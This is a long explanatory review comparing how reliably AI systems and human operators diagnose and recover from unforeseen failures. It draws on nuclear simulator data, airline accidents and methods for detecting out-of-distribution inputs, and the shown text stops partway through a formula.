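# Can AI systems diagnose and correct novel failures as reliably as people? Evidence, assurance methods and the limits of certification

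## What a novel failure is and what handling one requires

A novel failure is a loss of service or safety that a system's designers did not foresee and that its training data did not contain. The failure may be of a new type, have a new cause, or result only from a new combination of ordinary causes. People have dealt with such failures for most of the history of engineering. An operator notices that something is wrong, works out why, and tries a remedy. Learned systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, now do part of this work.

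Whether AI systems can handle novel failures as reliably as people depends on which people. When something unanticipated goes wrong on the International Space Station, according to McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, more than 80 specialists covering 22 console disciplines are available on the ground, with over 600 years of console experience between them. They often have data that the crew cannot see. A lone driver on a motorway has no such support. A claim of human-level reliability therefore needs to specify the failures, the people and the conditions. It then means that, under those conditions, the system handles those failures correctly at least as often as those people do.

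### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers often use the definitions of "failure", "error" and "fault" in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), although everyday speech treats the three words as synonyms. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

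*Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures*, a 2025 paper on error-correcting memory, uses a logic gate to show the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Suppose its output switches on a cooling pump, and one input wire has shorted to ground, so it always reads 0. The short is the fault. While the other input is 0, the fault is called dormant because the output should be 0 anyway. When both inputs should be 1, the gate still outputs 0, and that wrong value is the error. If the pump then stays off and the machine overheats, the machine has failed. If a second circuit starts the pump, the error doesn't cause a failure, and the short may go unnoticed for years.

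Diagnosis follows this path backwards, from the visible failure to the fault that explains it. The path can be longer than it looks, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. The terms vary between fields. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international software standard in which the error, a human mistake or a wrong state, comes first, and the fault is how it shows up in the software.

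A system can fail without any part breaking. Avizienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification is wrong. Learned systems are prone to a similar problem, in which every part works as intended but the situation is beyond what the system can handle.

### What a system has seen and where it may work

The training distribution is the process that produced a system's training examples, including which situations it generated and how often. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if that process would never, or hardly ever, have produced it. The operational design domain (ODD), by contrast, is a written set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) uses the running example of a lorry that drives itself on freeways. Its designers might restrict the ODD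 further, to dry roads in daylight.

The two boundaries can differ. A vehicle may be trained on plenty of snow footage even though its ODD forbids driving in snow. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous because no written rule requires the vehicle to stop. For example, a rider on a one-wheeled electric board may cross a dry road at noon, well inside the ODD, although no such board appears in the training data.

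The training distribution matters because, as Dietterich points out, the guarantees of learning theory are statistical and hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If a system in operation mostly meets inputs that the data covered poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data.

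Coverage is hard to determine, though. Camera images have so many pixels that every image lies far from every other, and developers often train on data collected for another purpose. The problem is worse for foundation models, which are large models that learn from very broad data and serve as the basis for many applications. They have a wider scope than any earlier learned system, and the committee adds that the range of conditions they cover is harder to characterise for safety purposes.

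The committee also distinguishes closed worlds, which engineers have fully mapped and modelled, from open worlds, where unfamiliar objects and behaviour will eventually appear. Much of the appeal of machine learning in safety-critical work is that it might let machines operate in open worlds, where novel failures are bound to occur.

### Three grades of novelty

"Novel" covers cases of very different difficulty, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from running them together.

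The mildest kind of novel failure is a known fault in a new place, such as an input wire that shorts to ground in a gate where nobody has seen this happen. A new combination of known faults is harder to handle. If the wire shorts while a filter is clogged, everyone would blame the low coolant flow on the filter and miss the dead pump. Avizienis and colleagues observe that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to stem from several coexisting faults. Designers can list single faults, but a list of 100 yields 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and nobody tests them all. The most extreme kind is a fault of an unknown type, such as a previously undescribed reaction between a new coolant and a seal.

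Success in diagnosing a known fault in a new place is weak evidence that a system can diagnose a fault of unknown type. With a known fault, the system only has to match the symptoms to a hypothesis it already has. A fault of unknown type is not among its hypotheses, so a program that picks the most likely entry from a list of 100 known faults will always misdiagnose it, however accurate the program is on those 100, and more examples of them will not help. The program has to reject the whole list and build a new explanation from knowledge of how the machine works.

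Even the mildest grade can make a system much less reliable. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, trained a spacecraft controller in simulation to cope with faulty actuators, the devices that turn commands into motion. Within the range of faults used in training, it recovered from 97.8% of cases where an actuator pushed the wrong way and 94.4% of those where it pushed too hard or too weakly. A conventional controller with no knowledge of faults recovered from none. On actuator faults outside that range, which were still a kind the designer had thought of, a retrained version recovered from 57–67%. Training on four times as much data from inside the range made that result worse, and Shojaei concludes that breadth of training matters more than volume.

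Experiments on language models have separated the grades more cleanly, though in mathematics and programming rather than machinery. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on one set of problems and tested it on others that differed in a controlled way:

| What the test demanded | Example | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| A known method on a harder case | From counting rectangles in an octagon to counting them in a dodecagon | Clear gains, uneven across subjects |
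| Two known methods together | Finding common factors and polynomial roots, then the common factor of two polynomials | Little gain, even where the model had mastered both methods |
| A new method | An equation on which the practised technique fails and a substitution works | Near zero in most settings |

In one family of logic puzzles, training raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On one task, the untrained model had done unusually well at finding a new method, and training made it worse.

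*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar comparison for programming tasks, but with a better result on combinations. The trained model solved 60–70% of tasks that combined skills it had practised only separately, while its success rate on tasks with qualitatively new dynamics again stayed near zero. The paper's explanation is that programs can often be joined part by part, whereas a mathematical proof may need a new idea to connect its pieces. If that is right, the difficulty of a combined fault will depend on whether its causes add up or interact.

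Neither experiment establishes the limits of today's strongest systems, which are far larger and have broader training, but the method of reporting each grade separately still applies. A real case can also fall between grades. For language models, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) adds a grade in which part of a combined operation is familiar and part is not. Many equipment faults probably belong in this grade because one unknown cause produces a set of well-known symptoms.

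### From noticing to falling back

To handle a failure, the system or someone watching it must notice that something is wrong, diagnose the fault, and then repair it. According to Dietterich, diagnosis requires a causal model of the machine and the ability to propose which components contributed to the failure. A repair removes the fault or its effects and restores service.

The next step is to confirm that the repair worked, and the fact that the failure has not recurred is weak evidence of that. Avizienis and colleagues note that most of the design faults remaining in large software are elusive, meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Such a fault can stop causing failures on its own just after an ineffective repair, then return a week later.

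When any of this goes wrong, the system needs a simpler behaviour to fall back on, such as stopping or calling a person. Spacecraft have safe modes for this purpose. Michael Johnson, chief technologist of the Engineering and Technology Directorate at NASA's Goddard centre, says in a NASA article on the fault-diagnosis program RAISR that safe modes waste valuable time because the spacecraft stops collecting scientific data.

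The steps multiply. Suppose that noticing, diagnosing, repairing and confirming each succeed 95% of the time, and that success at one step tells us nothing about success at the next. The chance that all four succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

Of 1,000 failures, the system would repair about 815 and confirm that the repairs worked. The other 185 would depend on the fallback. The system would not detect 50 of those, so something outside the chain would have to trigger the fallback for them. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

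Assuming that the four steps fail independently is convenient but usually wrong. If they always fail on the same cases, the chain succeeds 95% of the time; if they never fail on the same case, it succeeds 80% of the time. But each step and the whole chain can succeed 95% of the time even if the system handles no novel failures correctly. This would happen if one failure in 20 were novel and the system got every step wrong on those and every step right on the rest.

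There are good reasons to expect a failure at one step to make failures at other steps more likely. An unfamiliar fault is hard to notice for much the same reason that it is hard to diagnose. A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair, and then to the wrong check afterwards. Shared equipment can also cause several steps to fail. If one sensor supplies both the alarm and the confirmation, a fault in that sensor makes both unreliable. Avizienis and colleagues use the term common-mode failures for failures that arise from errors the available detectors cannot tell apart. The fallback can also interfere with recovery. In Shojaei's simulations, a safety mechanism that locked the craft into a holding mode could suppress a controller capable of recovering.

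### The dispute over learned systems

Sceptics hold that learned systems break down when they encounter something new. In the *Science News* article *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, Tremper (2026) judges that AI is not yet intelligent enough to steer through the unknown and keep travellers safe. *Space tech* (Camp, 2026) summarises for investors the argument that AI models are excellent at parsing large amounts of data but struggle with unprecedented events, so human experts should keep the final decision. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and a member of the National Academies committee, makes the broader claim that machine learning systems "tend to fail when they encounter novelty" (quoted in Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). He proposes an outer loop around the learned component that detects novelties, gathers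 data on them, then retrains and revalidates the system.

The sceptics object partly to the standard of success. Dietterich says machine-learning researchers have mostly cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. According to the National Academies committee, a 5% error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, but critical subsystems must achieve failure rates below one in a billion. The committee considers that gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

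The opposing argument is that general-purpose models may know enough to diagnose faults that are missing from their training data. A fault that is new to a machine's designers still obeys physics and travels through pipes, wires and code that behave in documented ways. An experienced engineer can often work out the cause of a breakdown without having seen it before, and a model with broad knowledge of physics, manuals and past incidents might do the same. The absence of that particular fault from its training data would then matter much less. Dietterich partly agrees. He suggests that the one-wheeled board would still be novel to a model trained on everything available, but that the model should have the right internal features to tell the board apart from known objects. He also maintains that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

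Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, argues for automation on the grounds that satellite fleets are growing too large for human operators to manage, but this is not evidence that AI can handle unfamiliar faults. Brown (2026), in *AI will not pilot future spacecraft like a human captain*, takes a middle position, in which AI recognises a local situation and chooses among actions that people have approved. His example is two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars in December 2025, 210 and 246 metres long. A model on Earth proposed the route, and engineers checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables on a digital replica before sending the commands. The drives show that AI can plan usefully under heavy supervision, but not what the model would have done with a fault that the replica did not reproduce.

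How well AI systems can handle novel failures depends largely on how many of those failures, in practice, are new combinations of familiar things. If nearly all of them are, broad knowledge could help a great deal, and the programming results give this some support. If faults of unknown type cause a large share of the harm, the sceptics' position is much stronger. It matters just as much whether a model can detect that a failure is beyond its knowledge, because a confident wrong repair may do more damage than a prompt call for help.

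A decisive experiment would inject faults from each grade into working systems and give an AI system and a stated group of people the same data, tools and time. It would score the whole chain, including false alarms and repairs that made matters worse. People have to take the same test because they also fail on unfamiliar faults, so a poor score for the AI system means little without theirs. The sceptics' general claim would hold if the AI system matched people on familiar faults but did much worse on faults of unknown type. Equal performance on the unknown types would cast doubt on it. Finding suitable faults may be the hardest part, because a general-purpose model may have been trained on the report of any published incident. The test therefore needs faults that arose or were devised after the model's training ended.

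## How reliably people handle failures they have not met before

Comparing AI systems with people requires a figure for human reliability. Nuclear power and aviation have some of the best data, because both industries rehearse emergencies in simulators and record how crews perform. However, most of these records cover failures that somebody had foreseen, so they provide less evidence about novel failures than their volume suggests.

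### Human error probability

The usual measure of human reliability is the human error probability, which is the number of errors people make at a task divided by the number of opportunities to make one. If operators misread a gauge twice in 1,000 readings, the probability is 0.2%. Regulators use these figures in risk models of whole plants, alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first looked for data on operator errors in reports of real events. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) reports that this effort covered only about 20 events by 2011 and lacked the numbers of successes and failures under the same conditions, which are needed to calculate the probability of an error. The commission therefore turned to the simulator sessions that operators attend several times a year. In its SACADA database, instructors break a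 scenario into small tasks, describe the conditions of each, and afterwards record how each crew performed. The database held about 25,000 results by 2018. A Korean counterpart, HuREX, relies on specialists who review videos and logs of the sessions.

To get from small tasks to a whole emergency action, analysts combine the probabilities. One such action is "feed and bleed", a last resort for cooling a reactor whose steam generators have lost their water supply. Operators inject water into the reactor's cooling circuit and release the heated water through valves. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, describe an analysis that splits the action into three tasks. Crews had failed to notice the need for such an action in 2 of 155 comparable cases, made the wrong decision in 4 of 1,169, and carried it out wrongly in 1 of 420. The chance that at least one task fails is

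1 − (1 − 2/155) × (1 − 4/1,169) × (1 − 1/420) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9%.

Two other analyses of SACADA data put the figure at 3.9% and 6.1%. They divided up the action differently or used different rules for which past cases were comparable. Even for an action with a written procedure, the estimates differ by a factor of three, and analysts still have to adjust them for the differences between a simulator and a real emergency, such as stress.

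The method is poorly suited to novel failures because it needs many attempts at the same task under similar conditions, and an unforeseen failure has no such history. The Korean method also gives operators no credit for an action outside the written procedures unless they have trained for it thoroughly. This caution is sensible in a risk model, but it leaves out the ability to improvise, which is supposed to be a human strength.

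### Crews diagnosing simulated emergencies

The most direct evidence on diagnosis comes from South Korea. Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed 105 recordings of 12 crews in a full simulator of their control room. After the reactor shut down, a crew first checked the plant's safety functions and then followed a flowchart to identify the event. Jung timed both steps together and counted the errors:

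| Simulated event | Runs | Wrong diagnosis | Late diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of reactor coolant | 49 | 6 | 2 |
| Ruptured steam generator tube | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Excessive steam demand | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of all feedwater | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Station blackout | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Crews made a diagnostic error in 15 of 105 runs, or 14%. All the errors occurred in the three kinds of event that included complex versions with extra malfunctions. Mean diagnosis time ranged from 320 seconds for the loss of all feedwater to 625 seconds for excessive steam demand. Not every error would have ended badly in a real plant, because instructors stepped in when a crew ran out of time.

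"Unexpected" here means only that the crew did not know which event was coming. Every event on the list had its own recovery procedure, and the flowchart led to it. These were therefore known faults in the sense used earlier, sometimes in combination. The plant's designers had also prepared for crews that could not reach a diagnosis. Those crews switch to a functional recovery procedure, which aims to keep the reactor safe whatever the cause.

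American figures are similar. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra) reports that in SACADA scenarios labelled "anomaly", crews performed unsatisfactorily on 8 of 69 diagnosis tasks (12%) but on only 1 of 92 decisions about what to do. With so few cases, the true rate for diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 21%.

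The HuREX results are broadly consistent with those from the other database, although they look better at first. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, found one error in 197 judgements of the plant's overall state and none in the diagnosis tasks, but there were only 12 of those. Crews that err 10% of the time would often complete 12 tasks without an error, and Park and colleagues estimate a diagnosis error rate of 3.9%, with an upper limit of about 14%.

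Crews do much worse when their instruments mislead them. In an international experiment that Xing and colleagues describe, a plant had lost its feedwater, and crews were supposed to start feed-and-bleed cooling once the water level in two steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the three level gauges had stuck, one at 16% and the other at 14%, so the gauges never showed two generators below 12%. Seven of ten crews failed to start the cooling when the real level required it. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a novel failure, because the crews had to notice that the readings their procedure relied on were wrong.

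Mistakes of this kind also tend to persist. In another simulator study in the same collection, five US crews worked through three hard emergencies and corrected only 1 of their 17 errors of understanding and 5 of their 18 errors in carrying out an action. A crew may notice that it has pressed the wrong button when the wrong light comes on, but it can fit much of the new evidence into a wrong theory of what is happening.

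Error rates also depend heavily on how familiar the task is. In German maintenance records from the collection, they range from about 1 in 10,000 for simple tasks that workers perform often to 1 in 3 for tasks they perform extremely rarely. These tasks involved carrying out work, not diagnosing faults, but the range shows that an average error rate can be a poor guide to rare situations.

### What the airline record shows

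Pilots seem to have a far better record. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a review for the US Department of Transportation, cites a joint industry and government working group that found that malfunctions were a threat on 20% of normal flights. The figure comes from audits in which trained observers watch crews at work.

*Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?* (Barshi, 2025), by NASA researcher Immanuel Barshi, compares how often pilots manage malfunctions with how often human error contributes to accidents. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jet airliners made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If pilots managed a malfunction on a fifth of those flights, they did so about 48.8 million times. Even if human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, it contributed to only 310. The paper concludes that human capabilities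 keep flights safe more than 628,865 times for every accident to which human limitations contribute.

The calculation corrects for a bias in aviation safety data. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, point out that the industry collects large amounts of data on errors and hardly any on occasions when people prevent trouble. Removing pilots would not necessarily prevent most accidents, even though human error contributes to most of them, because pilots may also have prevented many others. Holbrook and colleagues argue that any safety estimate for autonomous aircraft is suspect until researchers understand what human crews contribute.

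The ratio greatly overstates human reliability, though. It divides all accident-free flights by all accidents, so it counts the 195 million flights that had no malfunction to manage as human successes. Barshi defends this by arguing that pilots intervene in some way on every flight. The ratio falls to about 157,000 to one if it includes only flights with malfunctions and only accidents attributed to human error. This narrower ratio still counts every malfunction without an accident as a human success, although many would probably have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. It also counts flights on which the crew handled a fault badly but landed safely.

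A more basic problem for judging novel failures is that faults occurring on one flight in five are mostly routine, and crews have checklists for them. Chandra and colleagues describe a 1979 study of military pilots that sorted emergencies into grades much like the three grades of novelty, from familiar patterns with a rehearsed response to unpredictable emergencies with no ready response. The 48.8 million successes provide almost no evidence of how reliably crews handle the unpredictable ones.

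In an earlier study, Barshi and Barbara Burian examined 107 reports of abnormal and emergency events submitted to NASA's confidential reporting system. The crew handled the situation well in only 25 of them (23%). Pilots coped with emergencies for which they had trained thoroughly, but training covered only a few of the emergencies that occurred. Pilots have more reason to report an event that gave them trouble, so the 23% is not a success rate either. The two figures are biased in opposite directions, and the reliability of pilots in unfamiliar emergencies lies somewhere in the wide gap between them.

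Performance also depends on which system fails. Perez Gago's *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* compared investigation reports from 2000 to 2024 with an earlier study of the 1990s. Crews had become better at responding to hydraulic and electrical failures, where warning messages helped them. Their responses to failures of instruments, navigation and automatic flight systems were poor in both periods. These systems have many hidden dependencies, and one bad sensor can set off a confusing series of alarms. Novel failures may also be most likely in these systems. Chandra and colleagues cite an analysis in which accidents involving malfunctions tended to have failure modes that the designers had not anticipated.

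### Five accidents

Chandra and colleagues reviewed five accidents that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had chosen as instructive. The sample is too small and selective to give a success rate, but it shows what crews do when procedures don't cover the situation.

On Qantas flight 32 in 2010, an engine of an Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the fragments cut through wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics. The crew faced dozens of warnings, each with its own checklist, but no checklist covered them all together. They stopped climbing, stayed near the airport and spent about 50 minutes working through the checklists. When the program that calculates landing distance gave no usable answer, they revised the inputs until it did. The aircraft landed without injuries, with five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual two or three.

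Qantas flight 72 had a stranger fault two years earlier. A unit that supplies flight data sent brief false readings to the computers of an Airbus A330, and the computers twice pitched the nose down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The warnings kept returning, and the crew could not work out the cause. The pilots flew the aircraft by hand and diverted to the nearest suitable airport. Like operators using the functional recovery procedure in a nuclear plant, they recovered safely without a diagnosis, but they had to devise the procedure themselves.

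US Airways flight 1549 lost almost all thrust in both engines when it hit a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. The crew landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board got out, according to *Weehawken, New Jersey* (2010), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The cause was obvious within seconds, but the pilots had no suitable procedure, because the checklist for losing both engines was written for a high altitude and far more time. They had about three and a half minutes and did not get past the first part of the checklist.

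The other two aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and everyone on board died. Both had a feature called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down when a sensor showed it too high. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*, MCAS relied on one such sensor although the aircraft carried two. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots' manuals did not mention the feature. The crew could have stopped it with an existing checklist for runaway trim, a fault in which the tail surface that balances the aircraft moves by itself, but they did not recognise the problem amid other alarms.

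Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. Australian Aviation's *Human Factors* (2020) recounts how the pilots of Lion Air flight 43, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, switched off the automatic trim and landed safely. But they did not find the fault, and their report of the problem was incomplete. The faulty sensor stayed in place, and the failure recurred when the aircraft flew again the next morning.

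The failure was no longer new to the industry by the time of the Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 accident in March 2019, and regulators had told pilots which checklist to use. The crew did switch off the automatic trim, but they were flying too fast to move the trim by hand. When they restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they could not recover.

These last two cases were not simply human errors. Quartz reported that Indonesian investigators, in their final report on Lion Air 610, blamed Boeing's design as much as other factors, including regulation, maintenance and the crew. US investigators also concluded that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. There was earlier evidence against such assumptions. FAA guidance for test flights accepts a three-second delay before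 a pilot corrects an autopilot fault in cruise. But in a simulator experiment that Chandra and colleagues describe, 25 private pilots took 10.5 seconds on average to react to runaway trim, and only three chose the best response.

Chandra and colleagues attribute much of the difference between good and bad outcomes to the crews' experience and to time pressure, though they call their observations somewhat speculative. Experience fits the cases fairly well, but time pressure alone does not, since the crew of flight 1549 had less time than either 737 MAX crew. The aircraft's behaviour probably mattered as much. Flight 1549 had lost engine power but still responded to its controls, whereas MCAS kept undoing the 737 MAX crews' corrections.

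### What "human-level" can mean

An AI system that diagnosed 90% of failures correctly in a realistic test might or might not be human-level, depending on several choices about how to define "human-level".

The comparison depends partly on how skilled the people are. Park and colleagues compared nuclear engineering students with licensed operators on the same simplified simulator. When asked to identify the plant's overall state, students made 9 errors in 30 attempts and operators made none. The system would comfortably beat the students but probably lose to the operators, whose error rate is unlikely to exceed about 6%. Averages also hide large differences among professionals, as the two Lion Air crews show.

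How reliably people correct their errors also depends on how much help they have. In the full-scale Korean simulators, crews corrected 15 of 27 errors in gathering information, whereas licensed operators working alone on a simpler simulator corrected 1 of 12. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but having colleagues clearly helps with errors such as misread gauges. It seems to help less with wrong diagnoses, since crews corrected only 2 of 9 errors in interpreting the situation. An AI system might therefore match a lone operator and still fall short of a crew, especially one supported by engineers on the ground. The same caution applies to tests that compare AI systems with database administrators or physicians who may not consult anyone.

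Reliability can be measured per failure or per hour of operation, and the two measures can rank systems differently. If only 90% of the 48.8 million airliner malfunctions in Barshi's calculation had been handled correctly, about 4.9 million would have been mishandled. If even one in 1,000 of those had ended in an accident, there would have been about 4,900 accidents in ten years instead of 388. Measured per hour, however, a system can make up for weak diagnosis by having fewer failures to diagnose. For example, if people handle 95% of failures correctly and meet one every 100 hours, they mishandle one every 2,000 hours. A system that handles only 90% correctly but meets a failure every 400 hours mishandles one every 4,000 hours, which is half as often. For novel failures, the per-failure measure is more informative because they are too rare to show up in an hourly record.

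Whether people or AI systems handle a failure better can depend on how much time there is. Kim and colleagues found that urgent additional tasks made errors in gathering information about 4.5 times as likely, and the crews in Jung's study needed five to ten minutes to reach a diagnosis even with a flowchart. On flight 1549, a system that was right 90% of the time within ten seconds would have been more useful than a more accurate diagnosis after five minutes. Qantas 32 stayed in the air for nearly two hours, so the same speed would have gained little, and the fair comparison would be with five pilots who had time to check one another's work.

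## Recognising that a situation is new

Seven of the ten nuclear crews with stuck level gauges failed at the noticing step. A fault-diagnosis program can fail there too, and an ordinary classifier does so whenever it is given a new type of fault, because of how it computes its answer.

### Why a new fault gets an old name

A fault classifier assigns a set of sensor readings to one class on a fixed list. For a ball bearing, the classes might be "healthy", "inner-ring damage", "outer-ring damage" and "ball damage". The classifier, usually a neural network, first computes a number for each class, called a logit, which is higher the better the readings match that class. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities:

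pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities always add up to one, leaving none for a fault that is not on the list. Suppose that inner-ring damage produces logits of 1, 8, 2 and 1 for the four classes, which gives inner-ring damage a probability of 99.6%. Now suppose that the cage holding the balls apart cracks, a fault not on the list, and the logits are −5, 2, −4 and −5. No class matches well, but inner-ring damage is still the best match. Because every logit is 6 lower than before, the probability of inner-ring damage is again 99.6%.

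Engineers call the harder task open-set fault diagnosis. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) defines it using training data that cover k conditions of the machine, one healthy and the others faulty, and test data that add u new kinds of fault. The program has to classify the k known conditions correctly and reject the new faults as unknown.

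*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) detects new faults by measuring how far readings lie from each known class. Its method labels a fault unknown if the nearest class is more than 0.3 times as far away as the second nearest, or more than three standard deviations away. The first rule flags readings at distances of 4 and 10 from the two nearest classes because they don't clearly belong to either. It doesn't flag readings at distances of 20 and 100, but the second rule does if the standard deviation is 2.

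One of the paper's two datasets comes from Case Western Reserve University, where engineers cut pits of three sizes into the rings and balls of bearings. Each combination of location and size has its own label, so an "unknown" fault in such data can be a familiar kind of damage at an unfamiliar size, which is much less novel than a cracked cage.

### Four measures of unfamiliarity

Most detectors of novel inputs reduce each input to a single score. The simplest is the maximum class probability, the largest of p₁ to pₙ, and a low value suggests that the input fits no class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) says that this method still competes with much more elaborate ones. But the maximum probability cannot distinguish the cracked cage from real inner-ring damage, since it is 0.996 for both.

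The energy score avoids this mistake by using the logits directly, before softmax removes their overall level:

log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The score is 8.0 for the real inner-ring damage and 2.0 for the cracked cage. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the score, so a high energy means an unfamiliar input. The score works only if unfamiliar inputs produce lower logits, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

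Other detectors use features, the numbers that a network computes from an input on the way to the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features f lie from their average μₖ for class k, allowing for how much the features normally vary and which of them vary together:

Dₖ² = (f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records those variations, and the score is the distance to the nearest class. Suppose two features are the temperatures of neighbouring bearings, which usually rise and fall together. Each has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and their correlation is 0.9. If both are 2 degrees above average, the distance is 2.1. If one is 2 degrees above and the other 2 degrees below, the distance is 8.9, although neither temperature is unusual on its own.

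Reconstruction error needs no list of classes at all. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input x into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them as x̂. Engineers train it on normal inputs, and the score is the squared difference between the original and the copy:

(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

A simple autoencoder that can store only one number for the two bearings will store their shared rise or fall. It rebuilds the case with both temperatures 2 degrees up almost perfectly, but rebuilds the mismatched pair as two average temperatures, giving a squared error of 2² + 2² = 8. However, it would also accurately rebuild a pair in which both bearings are 10 degrees too hot, so it could miss a coolant failure that heats them equally. The Mahalanobis distance for that pair is 10.3, which is high enough to detect the failure easily.

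### From a score to an alarm

A detector raises an alarm when an input's unfamiliarity score reaches a threshold, τ. Engineers usually set τ using familiar inputs kept out of training, so that a fixed share of them, often 5%, cause false alarms.

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that the false-alarm rate can drift in operation because it differs between classes. Suppose that 1% of readings cause a false alarm when a machine runs slowly, and 9% when it runs fast. If the machine spends half its time at each speed, the overall rate is 5%. If it starts to run fast 90% of the time, the rate rises to 8.2%, although nothing new has happened.

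Engineers can measure a detector's false alarm rate. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), they cannot measure its detection rate, because nobody has a representative sample of the inputs that a system was not meant for. A test can show which of two detectors does better on one collection of such inputs, but not what share of all such inputs either would catch.

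The exception is a type of out-of-scope use that people can identify in advance. In the paper's example, half of all uses outside a vehicle component's intended scope happen because the vehicle has left Germany, and engineers can detect this 99% of the time. The overall detection rate is therefore at least 49.5%, even if a learned detector adds nothing.

Even a detector with a good and well-established detection rate can be nearly useless if novel inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is novel, and that the detector catches 95% of novel inputs and gives false alarms on 5% of the rest. A million inputs then produce these alarms:

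| Kind of input | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only about one alarm in 527 is genuine. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a camera that supplies 15 images a second would give an operator about 45 false alarms a minute. For half the alarms to be genuine, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A lasting fault is easier to detect because it produces thousands of strange inputs in a row, so the detector can wait for several before it raises an alarm. But harmless oddities, such as an unusual shadow, can also last long enough to trigger false alarms.

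In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about detecting computer intrusions. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and few reached 1 in 1,000. In the example above, even the lower rate would give about 1,000 false alarms for 95 true ones.

Test results can hide the problem if the test contains too many failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that flags failed runs by language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Between 97% and 99% of its alarms were correct, but 87% of the runs in the test had failed. At a setting that catches 63% of failures and gives false alarms on 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of the alarms would be correct if 5%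 of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed.

### What familiar examples can teach

All four detectors learn only from familiar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked under what conditions any algorithm could learn to detect novel inputs this way, however many familiar examples it had.

They found a condition that must hold whenever the share of novel inputs, α, is unknown. For every value of α, the best available rule has to satisfy

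lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on novel inputs

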